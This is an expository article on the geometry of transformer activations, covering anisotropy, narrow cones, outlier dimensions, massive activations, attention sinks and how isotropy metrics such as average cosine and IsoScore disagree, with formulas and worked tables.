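# Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and massive activations in transformer representations

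## Transformer activations as clouds of vectors

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. It turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called *activations*, and revises the vector layer by layer to predict the next piece. If each vector is treated as a point, the vectors from many texts form a cloud in a high-dimensional space. The cloud is *isotropic* if it has no preferred direction and *anisotropic* otherwise.

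Clouds from real transformers are usually far from isotropic. They tend to sit well to one side of the origin. A few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and a handful of tokens have values thousands of times the typical size. These distortions make it harder to store activations in fewer bits, compare vectors by angle, or break them into meaningful parts. Different papers also use the same words for different distortions, which makes the literature harder to follow.

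### From a token to a vector

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an embedding table supplies a starting vector of $d$ numbers for each. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe what happens next in Llama, Meta's family of open models, whose design later families such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow. Each layer contains two blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Every block reads a normalised copy of the token's current vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ and adds its output to the original:

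$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = \mathbf{h}_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}_i))$$

In an attention block, $F_i$ also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the *residual stream*, which is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier blocks have added. Nothing overwrites it, so a very large number from an early block stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative.

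RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_j$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h})_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{h})}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper replacement for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates. They guessed that the subtraction was dispensable, and practice has borne them out: Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use RMSNorm, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. (LayerNorm's average is one number per token, taken across coordinates. It doesn't remove the mean of the cloud, which is a vector taken across tokens.)

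Doubling $\mathbf{h}$ leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged, so a block receives the direction of the residual stream but not its length. Before the gain is applied, the squares of the output coordinates always add up to $d$, so one enormous coordinate pushes all the others towards zero.

Attention contains a normalisation of its own. An attention block has many *heads*, and each head computes a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$ for every token $i$. It scores each token $j$ up to and including $i$ by $s_{ij} = \mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a key, and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

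$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$. Softmax divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights add up to one whatever the scores are. Four tokens that all score −10 get a quarter each, just as they would if they all scored +10. A head therefore cannot give every token a weight of zero. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, use this constraint to explain why language models put surplus weight on the first few tokens, whatever they are, when nothing in the text matches the query well. They named those tokens attention sinks.

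### Describing a cloud

For $N$ vectors $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_N$, taken from one layer over many tokens, the mean and the covariance matrix are

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf{x}_n, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(\mathbf{x}_n-\boldsymbol{\mu})(\mathbf{x}_n-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top$$

The diagonal of $C$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance of the cloud along any unit vector $\mathbf{v}$ is $\mathbf{v}^\top C\,\mathbf{v}$. The *first principal component*, PC1, is the unit vector $\mathbf{v}_1$ that maximizes this variance, and its share of the total variance is $w_1 = \mathbf{v}_1^\top C\,\mathbf{v}_1/\mathrm{tr}(C)$. If a cloud with 4,096 coordinates varied equally in every direction, $w_1$ would be about 0.02%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026)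 reports values of $w_1$ from 70% to 99.9% in the middle layers of ten language models.

PC1 describes variation around the mean but not where the mean lies. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measures the mean's distance from the origin relative to the cloud's spread, using the ratio $\gamma = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. The ratio is below 1 in GPT-2, an early language model, and about 15 in AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. AlphaFold3's cloud is therefore small compared with its distance from the origin.

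Distance from the origin matters because of the usual way to compare two vectors, *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The angle is measured from the origin, not from the centre of the cloud, so two points in a cloud far from the origin have a cosine close to 1 even when they lie on opposite sides of the cloud.

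Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have coordinates by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network, to try to recover those directions. It computes a long list of numbers $\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$ from an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, where $f$ sets most entries to zero, and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$. In the common TopK variant, $f$ keeps only the $k$ largest positive entries; Delisle and Tan use $k=64$. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ has its own learned direction, called a *feature*, and researchers hope that each feature will match one concept they can name. Training penalizes the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so a direction in which activations are enormous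 counts for far more than the rest.

### Which tokens, which coordinates

Most of the confusion about these distortions clears up once we ask which tokens and which coordinates each one affects. The table shows five tokens with six coordinates each. The numbers are invented, but the two largest in magnitude are based on LLaMA2-7B. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports average values of 2,557 and −1,507 in a layer of that model whose median magnitude was about 0.2.

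| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 19 | **2500** | **−1500** |
| cat | 0.7 | −1.2 | 1.3 | 22 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| sat | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 20 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| down | 0.9 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 18 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| . | 0.9 | −1.3 | 1.1 | 21 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| *Mean* | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 20 | 500 | −300 |
| *Mean without "The"* | 1.0 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

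In coordinates 1 to 3, every token stays near (1, −1, 1). This shared vector is a *mean offset*. It can point in any direction, so no single coordinate has to look unusual.

Coordinate 4 is an *outlier dimension*, a fixed coordinate that is large for most tokens. Outlier dimensions also contribute to the mean offset, and in some models a single one supplies nearly all of it. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that in the last layer of XLNet, an older language model, coordinate 667 averages 180.0 while the others average −0.084. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) instead defines an outlier as a coordinate whose variance is at least five times the average. Coordinate 4 barely meets this threshold once "The" is excluded.

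The two bold entries are *massive activations*, extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. They find at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations of a short LLaMA2-7B input. A token with massive activations, like "The", is called a *spike token*. It is usually the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop, and one or two early blocks produce its extreme values.

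One spike token is enough to distort the summary statistics. The mean of coordinate 5 is 500, which is far from any token's value. PC1 points along coordinates 5 and 6 and accounts for more than 99.999% of the variance. Without "The", coordinate 4 accounts for 86% of the remaining variance. A similar effect occurs in some real models but not all. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, PC1's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

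Cosine similarity has the same problem. "Cat" and "sat" have a cosine of 0.998. Without coordinate 4 it is 0.79, and if the mean of the four ordinary tokens is also subtracted, it is −0.82. After RMSNorm (with all gains at 1), the row for "The" is roughly (0, 0, 0, 0.02, 2.1, −1.3), so the next block receives almost no information about that row's first four coordinates.

It is surprising that single coordinates stand out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that blocks read and write the residual stream through arbitrary matrices. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and have the same model with completely different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) conclude in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a large component should spread over many of the $d$ coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each, or 1/64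 when $d = 4{,}096$. If a fixed coordinate keeps standing out, something in the model or its training must distinguish the coordinate axes from other directions.

The table leaves out *attention sinks* because they are defined by attention weights, not activations. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of over 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), adds up the weight that each token $j$ receives, $\hat{A}_j = \sum_i a_{ij}$, and calls $j$ a sink if the sum exceeds $\tau$ times the average over tokens. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the average is also 1 and the test reduces to $\hat{A}_j > \tau$. The survey mentions 1,000 as a value for $\tau$, but this would miss every sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, where no token's sum can exceed 1,000. The survey also requires that a sink token carry little information, since a token can also receive heavy attention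 because its content is relevant.

Spike tokens and sinks are often the same tokens, and some models show every one of these distortions at once. They still come apart:

- **Anisotropy without outlier dimensions.** *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found the multilingual version of the language model BERT highly anisotropic, although no coordinate dominates its cosine similarities. The English version does have a clear outlier dimension.
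- **Outlier dimensions without massive activations.** Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, examined GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with a learned sink built into its softmax. Its real tokens show neither attention sinks nor massive activations, yet the outlier dimensions remain. In Qwen3-Next, no activation exceeds 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is larger than all others across tokens.
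- **Sinks without massive activations.** Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with a function that squashes each coordinate separately in place of RMSNorm. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while their measure of how common sinks are rose from 46% to 61%.

Outlier dimensions and massive activations share coordinates in some models but not in others. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them carried massive activations. But in Qwen3-235B, Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also persistently large on most others. Because the same coordinate can be an outlier dimension and carry a massive activation, the two terms have to be defined by patterns of values rather than by lists of coordinates.

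### One name for each

| Name | Tokens | Coordinates | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | all | any direction | activation mean |
| Outlier dimension | most | one, fixed | rogue dimension, outlier feature, outlier channel, emergent outlier, residual sink, dimension-level outlier |
| Massive activation | few | few, fixed | spike, token-level outlier |
| Attention sink | few | none (attention weights) | sink token |

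The term "rogue dimension" comes from *All Bark and No Bite*, "residual sink" from Qiu and colleagues, and "dimension-level outlier" from Simon and colleagues. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, by He, Noci and colleagues, uses "outlier feature", and the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* uses "outlier channel".

Some papers use a name from one row for a phenomenon in another. Delisle and Tan describe massive activations as "outlier dimensions", although the values they mean are concentrated in a few tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, define massive activations as large values in a few channels and leave tokens out of the definition, so it would also cover outlier dimensions. Papers also disagree about the large outliers that Dettmers and colleagues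 reported in 2022 in their work on 8-bit arithmetic. Simon and colleagues classify them as token-level, while Sun, Chen and colleagues treat them as whole coordinates that are large across many tokens, and contrast them with massive activations. The second reading seems better, because the criterion that Sun, Chen and colleagues took from Dettmers requires a magnitude above 6 on at least 6% of tokens, far more than the handful that carry massive activations.

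These papers use "dimension", "channel", "neuron" and "feature dimension" to mean a coordinate of the vector. "Feature" alone can mean either a coordinate, as in "outlier feature", or a learned direction that may involve every coordinate, as in a sparse autoencoder's feature.

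## The narrow cone

When the mean offset is large compared with the variation around it, almost all the vectors in a cloud point in roughly the same direction from the origin. Researchers call this a *narrow cone*. They usually detect it by drawing random pairs of vectors and averaging their cosine similarity. The closer the average is to 1, the narrower the cone.

The result depends on which vectors are paired. A model's input embedding table holds the tokens' starting vectors. Its output embedding table holds the vectors the model compares with the final residual stream to score each possible next token. The *hidden states* between the two tables are the values of the residual stream at each token and layer. Many studies also average the hidden states of a whole sentence or program into a single *pooled* vector.

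### Word vectors before transformers

Older methods gave each word one vector, whatever its context. One of them, skip-gram with negative sampling, trains a word vector and a context vector for every word. Training pulls a word's vector towards the context vectors of its neighbours and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen "negative" words. Mimno and Thompson, in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (2017), trained 50-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia articles. The word vectors formed a cone, in which every vector had a large positive inner product with their mean, and the context vectors pointed in almost the opposite direction. Using more negative samples strengthened the effect. The vectors from GloVe, a similar method without negative sampling, did not form a cone, and those of rare words pointed away from those of frequent words.

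However, a shared offset is more common than a cone. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) examined five sets of 300-dimensional English word vectors, including GloVe. In every set, the length of the mean vector was between about a quarter and a half of the average vector length. Subtracting the mean did not make the vectors isotropic, because much of the remaining variation lay in around ten directions. The top two largely tracked word frequency.

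### Random words in GPT-2

The best-known measurement on hidden states is in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which compared the transformers BERT and GPT-2 with ELMo, a recurrent network. Ethayarajh fed the models sentences from the Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016 and considered only words that appeared in at least five different contexts. For each layer, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarities between 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences.

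In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12, the last. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher averages in higher layers, though BERT's peaked in its second-to-last layer. The one layer without a cone was ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters and ignores context. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent in adding context, or at least a by-product of it. Context isn't necessary for a cone, though, since skip-gram vectors also form one.

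Ethayarajh also used these averages as a baseline. Suppose a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic cloud, that would mean context hardly changes the word's vector. But if random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word are on average less alike than two random words.

### From mean offset to cosine

A short calculation connects these averages to the mean offset. Write an activation as $\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ averages to zero, and let $\mathbf{y} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{z}'$ be a second, independent draw from the same cloud. The cross terms vanish on average, so

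$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}] = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$$

If all the vectors have about the same length, the denominator of the cosine is close to $\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})] \approx \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{z}\|^2}$$

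With $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 = 9$ and $\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{z}\|^2 = 1$, the average cosine is 0.9. Subtracting the mean leaves $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$, whose average cosine is about 0, but doesn't change the distance between any two points. In terms of Simon and colleagues' ratio $\gamma$, the formula is $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, so AlphaFold3's ratio of 15 corresponds to a cosine of 0.996. For the word vectors that Mu and Viswanath examined, the formula gives only about 0.06 to 0.29.

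The formula assumes that the two vectors are independent draws, which fails for two words from the same sentence because they share a context. It also assumes that the vectors have similar lengths, which fails when the sample includes spike tokens. For two tokens drawn at random, with replacement, from the five invented tokens in the previous section's table, the formula predicts an average cosine of 0.20, but the true average is 0.68. The prediction is too low because the single spike token greatly inflates $\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$, even though most pairs don't include it. An exact version scales every vector to length 1 first. For independent draws, the average cosine equals the squared length of the mean of these scaled vectors.

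The approximation works well for pooled vectors of computer code. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, ran three code models on 7,735 solutions to programming-contest problems and averaged the hidden states of each solution. They also divided the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors. If lengths are similar, the square of that ratio should match the cosine, and it nearly does:

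| Model | Length ratio, lowest to highest layer | Ratio squared | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.84–0.95 |

Individual tokens may be less similar than these cosines suggest, because pooling keeps the shared mean and averages away part of the variation. If the deviations $\mathbf{z}$ of 100 tokens were independent, averaging them would divide $\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$ by 100, and a token-level cosine of 0.5 would become a pooled cosine of 0.99. Tokens in one program are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. The texts were also all of one kind, so they have more in common than a random sample of code and prose would.

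### Measurements on current models

Input embedding tables mostly have no narrow cone. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, measured the tables of six models with between 135 million and 671 billion parameters:

| Model | Average cosine | Length of mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
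| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

A long mean vector makes a narrow cone only if the vectors themselves are not much longer. Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as far more anisotropic than the others because its mean is so long, but by the formula, its cosine of 0.05 implies a typical vector length of nearly 100, more than four times the length of the mean. SmolLM2 has the only pronounced cone of the six models, though its mean is a tenth as long as GPT-OSS-120B's. SmolLM2, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 each use one table for both input and output embeddings, so their figures describe the output embeddings too.

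Hidden states point in much more similar directions than input embeddings do. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares 5,000 random pairs of hidden states per layer in 21 models from five families, using text in ten languages. Among the six models chosen as representative, the average cosine ranged from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in OPT-6.7B, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B. Random hidden states in Qwen3-8B are therefore almost parallel, while random input embeddings in the larger Qwen3-32B are almost at right angles.

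Some samples of hidden states give lower numbers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares only the last hidden state of each prompt, across different prompts. The average cosine was about 0.8 in Pythia but only about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral, with little change from layer to layer. Holmström and colleagues tested other model families, so the lower numbers could come from the models or from the choice of tokens. The pattern across layers also varies. In the Llama models of *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), cosines jump in the second layer, fall back, stay fairly level through the middle and usually rise again near the end.

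Cones also occur outside the transformer. Mamba is a recurrent architecture that compresses everything it has read into a running state. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) gave a 130-million-parameter Mamba model ten sentences on unrelated topics. The final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. The average fell to 0.453 when they pooled the model's token outputs instead. Yet they report 0.9966 for pooled outputs on 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark. The sentences in such pairs are often close in meaning, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the pooled figures should be read with caution.

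A high baseline can distort comparisons between sentences. In Sentence-T5-base, a model that turns sentences into vectors for search and comparison, the average cosine similarity between random token embeddings is about 0.8. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found that repeatedly adding the token "lucrarea" to one sentence pulls its similarity to other sentences towards this average, whatever the sentences mean. They identified 868 such "sticky tokens" in 40 models.

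### Clusters inside the cone

Average cosine measures how narrow a cone is, but not how the vectors are arranged inside it. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99. At the layers Holmström and colleagues examined, 3,477 principal components account for 98% of the variance in OPT-6.7B, while two do so in Qwen3-8B. *All Bark and No Bite* found that one to three coordinates produce most of the cone in some models.

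The main qualification to the cone picture is that the vectors form separate groups. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved sheets within the larger space) in the vectors of models such as BERT. They argued that the space is isotropic when examined at this local level. The mean of all the vectors may then lie in empty space between clusters, and subtracting it leaves each cluster with its own offset.

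Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, tested the idea by sorting hidden states into clusters and subtracting each cluster's own mean. Their isotropy score is 1 for a perfectly isotropic cloud. BERT's score rose from 0.00005 to 0.01 when they subtracted the overall mean, and to 0.26 when they instead subtracted the mean of each of 20 clusters. The corresponding scores for RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, were 0.000003, 0.015 and 0.60. The hidden states of both models are therefore much closer to isotropic within clusters than as a whole, though BERT's score is still well below 1.

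GPT-2 did not follow the pattern. Its score never rose above about $10^{-41}$, which contradicts the conclusion of Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suspect that the conflict comes from using cosine as the test. After they centred GPT-2's clusters, the points still lay close to a line. If half the points on a line are on one side of the origin and half on the other, the cosines are all 1 or −1 and average to about 0, even though the points vary in only one direction. Their own score also has a weakness. Because it exponentiates the vectors' projections, longer vectors push it towards zero, so GPT-2's tiny values may partly reflect vector length.

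### Small angles and lost information

Activation vectors can be nearly parallel and still differ enough for a model to tell inputs apart. Adding the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to every activation can raise the average cosine from 0 to 0.99 without changing the differences between activations. A linear classifier that computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ makes the same predictions as before if its constant changes to $b-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}$.

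Inside a transformer, a large offset reduces the informative part's share of the vector that RMSNorm passes to the next block. In the example with $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 = 9$, that part makes up only a tenth of the squared length. The block's weights can filter out the shared direction and amplify the rest, unless the rounding error is much larger than the differences.

Experiments fit this account. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean from their skip-gram vectors, the correlation with human similarity ratings barely changed, going from 0.283 to 0.271 on one benchmark and from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. Wagh and Singh trained a small classifier on RoBERTa's sentence-summary vectors. These had an average cosine similarity of 0.9985, but the classifier still identified film reviews as positive or negative with 82.8% accuracy.

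Wagh and Singh trained a classifier on Mamba's final states, and it gave the same answer for all 1,043 sentences in a test of grammatical acceptability. They blame the cone, reasoning that the classifier received an almost constant input. But on the film reviews, a classifier trained on final states reached 79.0% accuracy, when a constant input would have allowed only about 50%. The states must therefore contain usable differences between sentences, so the small angle alone can't explain the failure on grammar.

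A cloud can become less isotropic as its information becomes easier to use. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that strict isotropy rules out clusters and so conflicts with linear classification, which works best when each class forms a group. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, observed such a change in five models answering multiple-choice questions. For the hidden states of each prompt's last token, they scored how evenly variance is spread around the mean. The score dropped sharply in the middle or later layers, at the same point as the states separated into groups by answer. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of answers decoded directly from Qwen3-8B's hidden states rose from 33% to 96% from one layer to the next.

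However, *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) reports that models predict text better when their representations of different contexts are more spread out. This is a correlation, and better training could produce both.

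## Measuring isotropy and why the metrics disagree

A cloud of vectors can lie far from the origin, spread unevenly around its own mean, or both. Average cosine detects the distance from the origin. In statistics, a distribution is isotropic if its covariance matrix $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that it has equal variance in every direction, wherever its mean lies. Papers on language models use "isotropy" for both properties, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about the same cloud.

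Three constructed clouds show how the measures differ. Each has 10,000 vectors of 100 coordinates.

- **Offset ball:** a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every coordinate, centred at a distance of 30 from the origin.
- **Centred line:** points spaced evenly along a straight segment whose midpoint is the origin. Their variance is 100, the same as the ball's total variance.
- **Ball with a spike:** 9,999 vectors from a round Gaussian cloud centred at the origin, each about 10 long, plus one vector of length 3,000.

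Only the offset ball is isotropic by the covariance definition.

### Measures that respond to the mean

The *average random-pair cosine*, the usual test for a narrow cone, is $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\cos(\mathbf{x}_m,\mathbf{y}_m)$ over $M$ random pairs. Any point cloud symmetric about the origin scores 0, even if all its points lie on one line. Some papers report one minus the average, so 1 means isotropy.

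The length ratio that Diera and colleagues reported for code models is the *mean-norm ratio*:

$$\mathrm{MNR} = \frac{\left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbf{x}_n\right\|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \|\mathbf{x}_n\|}$$

The square of this ratio approximates the average cosine only if the vectors have similar lengths, because long vectors dominate the ratio. For the five invented tokens in the first section's table, the ratio is 0.97 and its square is about 0.95, but the average cosine is 0.68.

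The *partition-function score* of Mu and Viswanath compares directions. For a unit vector $\mathbf{c}$, it adds up the exponentials of all the projections onto $\mathbf{c}$, then divides the smallest such total by the largest:

$$Z(\mathbf{c}) = \sum_n e^{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}_n}, \qquad I = \frac{\min_{\|\mathbf{c}\|=1} Z(\mathbf{c})}{\max_{\|\mathbf{c}\|=1} Z(\mathbf{c})}$$

An isotropic cloud centred at the origin should give nearly the same total in every direction, and so a score near 1. Expanding the exponential shows what else affects the score:

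$$Z(\mathbf{c}) = N + N\,\mathbf{c}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n(\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{x}_n)^2 + \dots$$

The second term depends on the mean and the third on the spread. Both grow with the length of the vectors, so the score depends on the units. The centred line scores about $10^{-6}$. Shrinking it tenfold raises the score to 0.63, and shrinking it a hundredfold raises it to 0.995, although the points still lie on a line.

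Mu and Viswanath report isotropy scores of 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe. Vector length probably explains much of this gap. GloVe's vectors are on average four times as long as word2vec's, but the length of the mean vector is a similar fraction of the average vector length in both sets (0.34 for word2vec and 0.38 for GloVe).

Nobody can check every unit vector, so Mu and Viswanath use only the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are the vectors. *CASE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, uses 1,000 random directions instead. For the offset ball, the exact score is about $10^{-26}$, but the eigenvectors give $10^{-13}$ and 1,000 random directions typically give about $10^{-8}$. The scores differ because one eigenvector points along the mean but none points the opposite way, and the random directions aren't close to either direction.

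The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary. In the ball with a spike, an eigenvector pointing towards the spike gives a score of practically 0. If the software returns its negative instead, the spike contributes $e^{-3000}$ to the total and the score is close to 1.

### Measures of spread

Other measures use the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $X$. If the mean has been subtracted, $\sigma_j^2/N$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component. The *top share* and the *matrix entropy* are

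$$p_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j \quad\text{with}\quad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

With centred data, $p_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$. The *effective rank* $e^H$ is the number of equally strong directions that would produce the same entropy. (Some papers compute it from $\sigma_j$ instead of $\sigma_j^2$, which gives a higher number.)

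*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally. A curved sheet has intrinsic dimension 2 even if it bends through a hundred dimensions. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2023) estimates intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In a $D$-dimensional cloud, the fraction of points whose ratio exceeds $r$ is $r^{-D}$, so a line fitted to this fraction against $r$ on logarithmic axes has slope $-D$. Moving or rescaling the cloud doesn't change the ratios, and a few distant points barely affect the fit.

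### IsoScore step by step

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, start from the covariance definition and measure how far a cloud departs from it:

1. Rotate the cloud so that its axes are the principal components. This removes all correlations between coordinates.
2. List the variances along the new axes, $\boldsymbol{\lambda} = (\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d)$.
3. Rescale the list to length $\sqrt{d}$, the length of a list of $d$ ones: $\hat{\boldsymbol{\lambda}} = \sqrt{d}\,\boldsymbol{\lambda}/\|\boldsymbol{\lambda}\|$.
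4. Compute the isotropy defect $\delta = \|\hat{\boldsymbol{\lambda}}-\mathbf{1}\|/\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt{d})}$. It is 0 if all variances are equal and 1 if only one is non-zero.
5. Convert the defect to a fraction of dimensions in use: $\phi = \left(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt{d})\right)^2/d^2$.
6. Stretch the result, which runs from $1/d$ to 1, so that it runs from 0 to 1: $\iota = (d\phi-1)/(d-1)$.

Substituting each step into the next removes most of this machinery:

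$$\iota = \frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The *participation ratio* (PR) is a standard count of how many directions share the variance. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR is $k$ and IsoScore is $(k-1)/(d-1)$. In two dimensions with variances 3 and 1, PR is 1.6 and IsoScore is 0.6.

### Scores for the three clouds

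These values follow from the formulas, ignoring sampling error. Bold marks a score that would normally count as isotropic.

| Measure | If isotropic | Offset ball | Centred line | Ball with a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.90 | **0** | **0** |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0 | 0.95 | **0** | **0.03** |
| Partition score (eigenvectors) | 1 | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0 or **1** |
| Top share, not centred | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
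| Top share, centred | 0.01 | **0.01** | 1 | 0.90 |
| Effective rank, not centred | 100 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Effective rank, centred | 100 | **100** | 1 | 2.2 |
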